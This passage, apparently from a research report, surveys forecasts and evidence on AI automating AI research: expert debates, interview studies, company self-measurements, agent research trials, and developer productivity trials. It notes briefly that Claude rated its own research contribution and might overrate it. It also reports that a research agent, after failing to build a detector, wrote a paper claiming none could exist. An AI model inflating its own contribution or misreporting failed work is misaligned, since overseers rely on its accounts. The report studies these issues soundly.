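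On this view, slow adoption delays AI's abilities as well as its effects, because AI can't learn from work that nobody gives it. Anyone who accepts this argument therefore has a reason to expect a long timeline even in the strict sense.

Ajeya Cotra, who then advised the foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, replied that skills learned where data is plentiful may carry over to work where it is scarce. Companies can train AI on games, code and simulations, and on tasks inside their own offices. As an illustration, she suggested that 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real examples a model needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000.

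Narayanan agreed that such a result would count heavily against him. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding or driving a car, mostly in a laboratory. But neither he nor Cotra knew of a good general test. To show that a model has learned something new, a tester must know that it was not in the training data, which AI companies do not disclose. Narayanan mentioned an experiment in which a model had to learn a language from a phrasebook, but Cotra found it unsatisfying because it did not require fluency.

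Narayanan also pointed to the harm that mistakes can do. A tool that writes research reports can make an error without doing much harm, whereas a shopping agent may spend its user's money on the wrong thing. This part of his argument applies less to AI research than to most other work, because AI experiments run on computers and produce data quickly. A failed small experiment wastes only some computing time, although computing power may be scarce.

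Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about why AI often works in demonstrations but fails in use, a problem Narayanan calls the capability–reliability gap. In 2025 he saw no evidence that more computing power alone would close the gap. Cotra thought AI was still below human level at one or two general abilities, especially noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. She argued that once AI reached human level at these, it might become reliable without long practice in every kind of work. Narayanan thought slow improvement was most likely but accepted that it was not logically necessary.

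He also asked why AI's uneven abilities should even out, since training on problems with clear answers seemed to be making them more uneven. Cotra expected companies to fix the remaining weaknesses, perhaps all at once, because a fully general system is what they most want to build. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems in 2026 and found larger differences between cognitive abilities than between model families. This suggests that rival companies' models tend to have the same weaknesses.

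In five of the 25 transcripts from Field and colleagues' interviews on AI research, researchers discussed the quality or quantity of data as a possible limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the supply of training data after 2030 among the constraints for which evidence is scarce, along with energy, chips and investment.

### Capable AI that spreads slowly

Narayanan expects AI to transform work over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. He argues that when AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, employers redefine the job around the rest. He compares AI to the internet, which every company now needs but which did not replace their staff.

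Employers also have a practical reason to hesitate, because a benchmark score shows how often a system succeeded on test questions but not where it will fail in a particular office. Prunty and colleagues argue that being able to predict a system's failures matters more than how often it succeeds. Staff can handle the cases it gets wrong themselves if they know which ones those are, but if its failures follow no pattern, they have to check everything, which uses up much of the time saved. They say this uncertainty partly explains why AI's promised productivity gains remain largely unrealised.

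Cotra accepts that AI could take a long time to reach the most cautious users, such as those in medicine and law. She is more concerned about where AI first has very large effects. AI companies could use their best systems mainly to develop better ones and put little effort into products for others. People outside these companies would then see few changes until a much more capable system appeared.

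Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to come from wide use. He and Cotra did agree on evidence that would help settle the question. He said he would change many of his views if AI companies were quickly giving their systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move significant sums of money. Anthropic's figures on its own use of Claude are a step toward such evidence, but they cover research and coding, not purchasing or finance.

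### Robots, repairs and the last 1% of tasks

The longest delays appear in forecasts that include physical work. Cotra and Lee discussed "self-sufficient AI" in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). The term means AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and grow without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

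Lee has much less doubt about AI's intelligence. Cotra recalled him writing that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His doubts come from watching machines that worked well spread slowly. In about 2020 he saw small delivery robots carrying lunch around a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still uncommon. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

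Lee argues that humanoid robots still lack the touch and precision of a human hand and break down too often. He expects that producing between 100 million and a billion affordable robots will take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds a prototype with all the necessary human abilities. Cotra replied that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that poor control software probably limits these robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing designs more useful.

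Their dates also depend on how many robots AI would need. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, production doubles every year and no robot wears out. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, which could be enough for Cotra, who speaks of needing millions. The total would pass Lee's lower figure of 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. If the robots broke down after a few weeks, as Lee fears, reaching those totals would take longer.

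Lee also expects people to keep the last few tasks in many jobs. A simple machine fixed to a factory floor can often do nearly all the work cheaply if someone brings it parts and repairs it. A company gains little by building a humanoid robot for the remaining 1%. These tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile needs a person there. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks together, just as language models learned conversation, coding and essay writing from one broad body of training data.

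Some knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. Cotra also said that a sufficiently capable AI could work out what was missing by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

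Cotra and Lee named developments over the next two or three years that would change their minds. Cotra would push back her date for the robot path if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines did not take over more of the work that goes into making chips and power. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoid robots quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were still poor. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role.

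## Which tasks experts expect AI to take over first

AI researchers disagree by decades about when AI will automate their work, but they largely agree about which parts it will automate first. All eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 thought automation over the next five years would centre on writing and fixing code. They expected people to keep choosing what to study and interpreting the results for longer.

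### A map of AI research

Owen used his participants' accounts of their working days to divide AI research into eight tasks. He then rated how easily AI could automate each one. The ratings are his own summary of the interviews.

| Task | What it involves | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction, thinking of ways to improve a system | Harder | It needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
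| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into an experiment plan, setting priorities | Unclear | Researchers disagree about how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Writing the first working version of a program or dataset | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving |
| Performance engineering | Making existing code faster or fit for large-scale use | Unclear | AI had made no clear progress by 2024, and opinions about its reasoning and reliability were mixed |
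| Debugging | Reproducing errors, finding their causes and fixing them | Easier | Fixing even simple errors helps, and a fix is easy to check |
| Organising training | Allocating computing power, investigating network and hardware faults | Unclear | Training data leave out many of the details, but this may not be a major obstacle |
| Monitoring training runs | Watching for failures and resolving them | Easier | The work is often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
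| Analysing results | Deciding whether results support a hypothesis, and why | Harder | It needs deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

Detailed planning may be easier to automate than it sounds because researchers already delegate it. A senior academic often comes up with a project idea and leaves a student to plan the experiments, which an AI system could in principle do instead.

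The tasks do not follow a fixed order. Someone programming a new model design may see a strange result, guess at the cause and run a small experiment to check, so debugging already includes forming hypotheses and interpreting results on a small scale. This supports the view that a system good at coding is also close to being good at research, if forming small hypotheses about a faulty program takes the same skill as forming large ones about how to build AI.

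Owen also found that the most important tasks take the least time. Six of the eight participants stressed how much depends on planning, yet they set aside little time for it. Good engineering can't make up for an unimportant topic. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one estimated that debugging might take 70% of coding time, counting everything after a program first fails. AI could therefore do the work that takes most of the hours in AI research while people still made the most important decisions. This makes any figure for the share of research that AI does hard to interpret.

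### From faster researchers to the full research cycle

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 17 of whom described AI taking over research gradually. The paper divides this process into three stages: AI makes researchers faster, then does sub-tasks they delegate, then carries out full research cycles. The first two are hard to separate. Participant 7, a scientist at a frontier AI company, expected the first stage to bring a coding assistant that made them five times faster, and described the second as an assistant working at three to five times their own speed. Participant 6, also a company scientist, saw no sharp distinction and expected automated research to look like an increase in the labour supply.

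The full research cycle is easier to recognise because people no longer set the direction. It requires AI to do the two tasks that Owen rated harder, high-level planning and analysing results. Delegation can begin with prototypes and debugging, so someone could consistently expect delegation (the second stage) in 2026 and the full cycle (the third) in 2060.

### Having ideas and recognising good ones

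The date of full automation depends heavily on whether AI can choose good research ideas as well as carry them out. In Field's study, 15 interviewees, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between these two abilities.

Many participants thought AI lacked creativity. Participant 17, a PhD student, said that language models could brainstorm simple ideas but doubted they could produce one that would change the whole field. Such an idea is rare by definition, and the student argued that models tend to learn what is most common in their training data.

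Two other interviewees thought rejecting bad ideas was the harder part. A hypothetical example shows why this could hold research back. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good, and then chooses which to test. If it approves 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, it will test 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so 92% of its experiments will be wasted. Proposing twice as many ideas would double the number of experiments without reducing the wasted share. If the AI approved only 1% of the bad ideas, nearly half of its experiments would test good ones.

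Judgement matters less when experiments need little computing power, because AI can try everything. It matters most for methods that work only in very large models, where a single test can use a lot of it. People find this kind of judgement difficult too. Participant 17 pointed out that experts with decades of experience struggle to predict which ideas will be important.

If AI lacks only judgement, progress could come quickly, because better judgement would let it use the ideas it already produces. But even perfect judgement would not be enough if AI can't think of the important ideas, because it would have none to select.

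### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies' accounts of their own work suggest that they have reached the stage of delegating sub-tasks to AI. These accounts rely on the companies' own figures, and the companies have a commercial interest in appearing advanced.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Company leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

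Performance engineering, which Owen rated unclear in 2024, now looks like one of AI's strengths. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The results allow a fair comparison between models, but they don't show how much faster real training could become, because the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was.

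Anthropic also describes a software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation, and Claude traced the problem to a single obscure setting in about two hours, which the company says would normally take two to three days. One success proves little about reliability, but it shows AI doing the kind of troubleshooting that Owen's participants thought training data might not cover.

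Anthropic has since tried to measure automation across all its research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, level four on the six-level automation scale, means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, which includes this 26%.

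Claude had not reached level five in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person. Anthropic based its figures on Slack messages and other internal records. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figures would be too high if Claude overrates its own contribution.

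OpenAI similarly says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

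OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, which Owen had rated easier to automate. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong.

High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output. This fits Owen's map, but it is weak evidence that AI can't plan. Even if AI chose every project, planning would be a small part of what it wrote, because a decision to drop a project may take one paragraph while the code for its replacement takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that humans still do this work.

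The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Such a system would need the ability that many of Field's interviewees expected to be hardest for AI.

### Measuring AI's judgement

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose a better next step than a human researcher. In records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had each propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

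These were moments when people had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20%. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons when people chose badly and 20% when they chose well, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if people chose badly at least 68% of the time (0.30 / 0.44). Good researchers presumably do better than that. The improvement from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgement is getting better, but the results do not show that it is better than a researcher's.

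In another Anthropic project, agents designed all their experiments on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

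The scoring rubric also gave the agents a clear measure of progress, which much of AI research lacks.

### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

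One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that analyses tables could detect that new data differ from the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before seeing any results, 9 of 11 collaborators on the project expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but people had to fix only one software bug, in the program that ran the agents.

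Even so, the original authors rejected both papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. They also found the writing very hard to understand, although one of Owen's participants had called writing the paper the easiest part of research.

The agents had started well, with initial hypotheses that resembled the original authors' early approaches. But they tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. After its early attempts to build a detector failed, the other agent wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

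The agents also responded poorly to good advice. Separate AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws in their drafts that the human experts later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance through repeated rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

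Neither explanation from Field's interviews fully accounts for these failures. The agents had reasonable ideas at first, and the AI reviewers could identify serious problems, but the agents failed to turn that criticism into a better plan. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

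The AI reviewers may also have been worse at judging papers than they seemed, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' own reviewer usually chose "weak reject" for work that the experts considered far below the standard.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues say that several core members of their team, which includes Narayanan, are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence, and that this could have affected how they designed the study or interpreted the results. They published the reviews and many of the records so that others can check their conclusions.

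The team also repeated the experiment about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

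### Results that would settle the question

A larger version of this experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Agents and human researchers could answer several dozen unpublished questions with similar resources, and specialists could grade the papers without knowing who wrote them. If the agents did as well as good researchers, people who expect late automation because AI lacks ideas would lose their main reason. If several more generations of models did all the engineering but still didn't match good researchers, people could keep delegating more work to AI while full automation remained distant.

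A second experiment could test judgement separately. Human experts and AI would rank a set of untested ideas, and researchers would then test all of them, even those both ranked low. The set would have to be large because very good ideas are rare. If one idea in 100 is very good, a random set of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none.

Participant 17 named a more practical milestone, in which AI proposes a new approach to post-training (refining a model after its initial training) and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. This would show that AI can find at least one important idea, but not how often.

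Even these results would not show how much AI progress depends on original ideas. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks. It also argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much work at leading companies resembles the open-ended questions they chose. If Anthropic is right, AI could do most of the work of improving AI before it can do research at the level of a good conference paper.

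### Tasks outside AI research

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers about particular tasks in other fields. They expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. They gave later dates for retail work (2031), writing a bestselling book (2049) and surgery (2053). The earliest dates are for work with many written examples to learn from, but respondents also gave an early date for truck driving, which is physical work.

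In the 2023 survey, respondents gave at least an even chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, creating a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new work, and downloading a language model and training it further without help. The last of these is an AI research task. In PostTrainBench, a test listed by Kirgis and colleagues, agents now attempt a version of it by improving small language models within a fixed time.

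Owen notes that respondents to the 2023 survey tended to agree that AI research is among the harder occupations to automate fully. They could still expect AI to take over many research tasks early.

Participant 17, a student, expected AI to reach milestones in biology, chemistry and drug discovery more slowly than in AI research, even if it was just as good at coming up with ideas, because ideas in those fields take longer to test. An AI researcher can often test an idea on a computer, but a chemist who thinks they have found an effective drug may need months or years of laboratory work to prove it.

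## Whether capable AI would save researchers' time

Researchers who expect the same AI systems in the same year can still disagree about how much research those systems will automate. In 2024, Owen asked his eight interviewees to imagine an AI agent that could do two particular tasks on its own. Their answers included both that it would take over most of the working week and that it would save a few days per project.

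### Two tests and eight reactions

One task was to give a language model *sparse attention*, which relates each word to only some of the others. The other was to fix a CUDA concurrency error, a fault in a program for a graphics chip. (CUDA is the chipmaker Nvidia's system for writing such programs.)

Five of the eight told Owen that an agent able to run well-defined experiments, such as the one on sparse attention, would greatly speed up AI research. Six said the same of an agent that could debug. Estimates of how much time the experiment-running agent would save varied widely. One researcher said it would automate 60% of their time, and another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

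If AI took over 60% of a person's work and needed no supervision, the person could finish 2.5 times as many projects (1 / 0.4). Saving three days on a project of 60 working days would raise output by only about 5%.

Much of this difference comes from the researchers' jobs. The one who said 60% had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the test closely matched that person's work. The one who said hours or days thought this programming task was simple. Both may be right about their own work, but neither estimate applies to AI research as a whole. Owen also reports one participant's warning that the effect could vary greatly between research tasks, so hours saved may be a poor guide to how much faster research would go.

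Participants agreed more about debugging, but they had different bugs in mind. The sceptic who expected to save hours or days wanted help with programs that run without an error message but produce mathematically wrong results. An agent that fixes only explicit errors would not help with those. Three others thought automating even fairly easy debugging could make a significant difference. One of them said an agent could suggest a fix or the next experiment, so that simple errors no longer slowed the researcher down.

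The two participants who were pessimistic about automation thought research depended on harder and more open-ended work than the two tests covered, so an AI system passing both would not have changed their minds about how much research AI could automate.

### The cost of checking

An agent saves a researcher time only if checking its work takes less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand. The researcher gives it to an agent, spends *c* hours checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, the researcher spends *c* + (1 − *p*) × 10 hours on average.

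| Agent's success rate | With 2 hours of checking | With 5 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 95% | 2.5 hours | 5.5 hours |

In this invented example, an agent that succeeds half the time saves three hours if its work is easy to check and none if it is hard to check. A more reliable agent saves more time in both cases. But even a perfect agent would take two hours of the researcher's time when the work is easy to check and five when it is hard, unless the researcher trusted it enough to check less.

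This helps explain why more participants saw value in automated debugging. A researcher can often test a bug fix by running the program again. It is harder to check an agent's report that a new training method does not work, because a good method may have failed due to errors in the agent's code.

Some of the work may also be too new for an agent to do reliably. One of the optimists pointed out that a "well-defined" experiment could mean one that resembles examples in the agent's training data, or one where the agent gets the same documentation as a human researcher. An agent that can do only the first kind is less useful, because new research rarely has close precedents.

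### Learning by writing the code

Two of Owen's participants objected that even with a perfect agent, researchers may need to know in detail how an experiment works to interpret its results and think of the next one. The sceptic about the sparse-attention test argued that someone doing new work learns from each decision they make while writing the code, and needs to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. On this view, programming is partly a way of thinking about the problem, so a researcher who delegates it would have to gain that understanding some other way.

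Senior researchers' experience suggests that people can direct research without writing all the code themselves. Owen found that these researchers spend less time on engineering as they begin to manage others, and one participant said that people in AI who don't do engineering almost always manage those who do. However, these managers can question the person who wrote the code, and another participant found that AI explained its code less well than a human engineer would. The objection therefore applies most to exploratory work, where small choices in the code may matter, and much less to routine work, such as restarting a failed training run.

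Three participants mentioned the cost of computing power. They thought that if agents needed a lot of it, laboratories might prefer to use spare capacity for experiments and larger models. How much agents need will depend on what they do, since writing a program takes far less computing power than training a model to test it.

### What trials with programmers found

Owen's participants estimated the effects of agents that did not yet exist. Researchers have since measured how today's AI tools affect programmers, whose work overlaps with the engineering side of AI research.

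*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

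The developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, machine learning experts predicted 38%, and economists 39%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. If experienced programmers can be wrong about the direction of an effect they have just experienced, there is even less reason to trust researchers' guesses about future agents.

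Screen recordings showed that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, presumably because they had less to gain from help. But the sample was too small to show how much each factor contributed to the slowdown.

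Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming, and consider it compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. For AI research, METR's result is most relevant to engineers improving a large, established training system, and much less relevant to a researcher writing a short prototype to test an idea.

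The 2025 result is also out of date. METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the original group. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

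METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join the study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, so the study probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who used several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Based partly on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has only very weak evidence of how much.

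### More code and more to review

Company records cover more people over a longer period, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for review before they become part of the main program.

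The number of pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Causes other than AI could explain some of this increase, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

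The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also could not separate the benefit of practice from improvements in the AI models over the same period. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects.

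The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was about 12%, and the researchers could not rule out that it was zero. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down in mature projects, and suggests that AI might help more with prototypes in AI research than with established systems.

The additional code also had to be checked. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review became much more common. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval than comparable ones without the label.

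Less human review did not obviously lower quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But that is a weak test for research code, because customers may notice when a fault makes a company's product fail, while a fault in an experiment can produce a plausible but false result. Researchers who save time by checking less may lose at least as much time following up false results.

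Pull requests also measure activity, not the value of what people produce. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into more pieces, but He and colleagues did not measure how much the added code accomplished. In AI research, the valuable output might be a method that improves the next model. A laboratory could run many more experiments without finding many more such methods, although ruling out bad ideas would still be useful.

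### Short tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's data on its own research tasks come closer to the work that Owen's participants described. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam used the data to argue that AI research is much harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimated that they had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's tests, the Mythos preview had the same success rate on tasks of about three hours. Naam also estimated that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for January to July.

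Naam's later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses newer figures from OpenAI and Google. It estimates that OpenAI's systems succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks, and Google's on nine-minute tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

These lengths are not directly comparable with METR's. METR bases its times on skilled programmers in general, and Naam notes that specialists may do some of the same tasks up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are for specialists, a three-hour task in METR's tests could be about an 18-minute task by OpenAI's measure, and most of the difference would disappear. Naam finds a larger gap, a factor of 33, when he compares OpenAI's data with estimates for newer models. But those estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's tests of the models.

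The success rate may also have stayed flat because researchers give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, so AI could have become more useful even though the rate did not rise. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to give each new model the same set of tasks.

Naam's evidence is strongest on full automation. An agent that needs help every quarter of an hour can't run a project for weeks, but it may still save a researcher a lot of time. If a person spends 20 minutes correcting an agent once during a six-hour task, the task would not count as an unaided success in OpenAI's data, although the researcher would have saved more than five hours. In the terms of Owen's interviews, Naam's data are about whether AI can replace researchers, and they don't show how much it helps them.

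METR's investigation of Anthropic is evidence that AI's help to researchers is substantial. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Outsiders can't properly check this guess, because METR's report relies on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of AI ability. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

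### Testing agents or measuring researchers

Near the end of each interview, Owen asked how to detect whether AI is speeding up AI research. Five of the eight interviewees suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools. The two most optimistic about automation clearly preferred testing whether agents could do research tasks alone. The two pessimists were the most emphatic about studying researchers' productivity, and the others saw benefits in both.

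The participants' preferences followed from what they expected to happen. AI may save people more time each year without ever finishing a task alone, so someone who expects it to remain an assistant will learn little from a test that it fails every year. Three participants were particularly concerned that tests of agents would miss this kind of progress. Someone who expects agents to replace researchers wants to know as soon as agents can do so, and a measure of how well people work with an assistant may give no warning of that.

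One of the pessimists saw a reason to test agents as well, because an agent able to replace people could speed up research far more than an assistant could. The change from helping people to replacing them was therefore a crux for this pessimist, who did not expect it soon.

Productivity figures can also lag behind AI's abilities. At the company He and colleagues studied, output took ten months to reach the target, and developers' gains grew as they used AI more. A test could reveal a new ability on the day a model was ready, but not whether researchers trusted the model or how long they spent checking its work. Owen suggests using both methods.

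Participants also proposed ways to make tests of agents more informative. Four wanted a range of problems and difficulties, so that a model could not do well just because one task resembled its training data. Two wanted tests to measure reliability, for example by comparing an agent's average result with its best. Another suggested splitting the sparse-attention task into perhaps 15 steps and grading each, which would show whether an agent that failed the whole task could still write the code or choose the settings.

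Measuring AI's effect on productivity has become harder as AI has become more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and choosing the tasks itself. If METR chose the tasks, developers could not hold back the ones they most want to use AI for, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. Developers' choice of which tasks to submit would then distort the results less, but those who rely on AI most would be even harder to recruit.

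Owen recommends measuring productivity over whole research projects, starting with small ones. Such a trial would include the hours researchers spend checking an agent's work, relearning what its code does and following up its mistakes. It could test the sceptics' claim that capable AI need not save researchers much time. They would be right if AI did most of the programming and projects still took about as long to produce equally good results.

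## How much faster AI research would go

Even if AI could do everything an AI researcher does, it would still have to wait for experiments to run. Testing a new training method often means training a model, which takes computing power and time. Researchers disagree about how much this limit, called the compute bottleneck, would slow research. Some expect fully automated research to make ten years of progress in one or two, while others expect it to go only two or three times as fast as today.

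### Thirty fast copies of every researcher

The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed in 2024 imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power for experiments grew only at its usual rate. This 900-fold increase in mental labour may be feasible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

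The table shows their estimates for one of their own past projects and for the field as a whole.

| Researcher | Past project | Years of normal progress | Years needed with the copies | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | | 10 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
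| 4 | | 10 | 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | | 10 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 |

Forethought's summary gives a range of 2 to 20 times, and Researcher 1's three-year estimate falls below it. Researcher 3 called the project estimate conservative and saw some chance that eight months of work would take two to seven days, or roughly 35 to 120 times as fast. The researchers stressed how uncertain they were.

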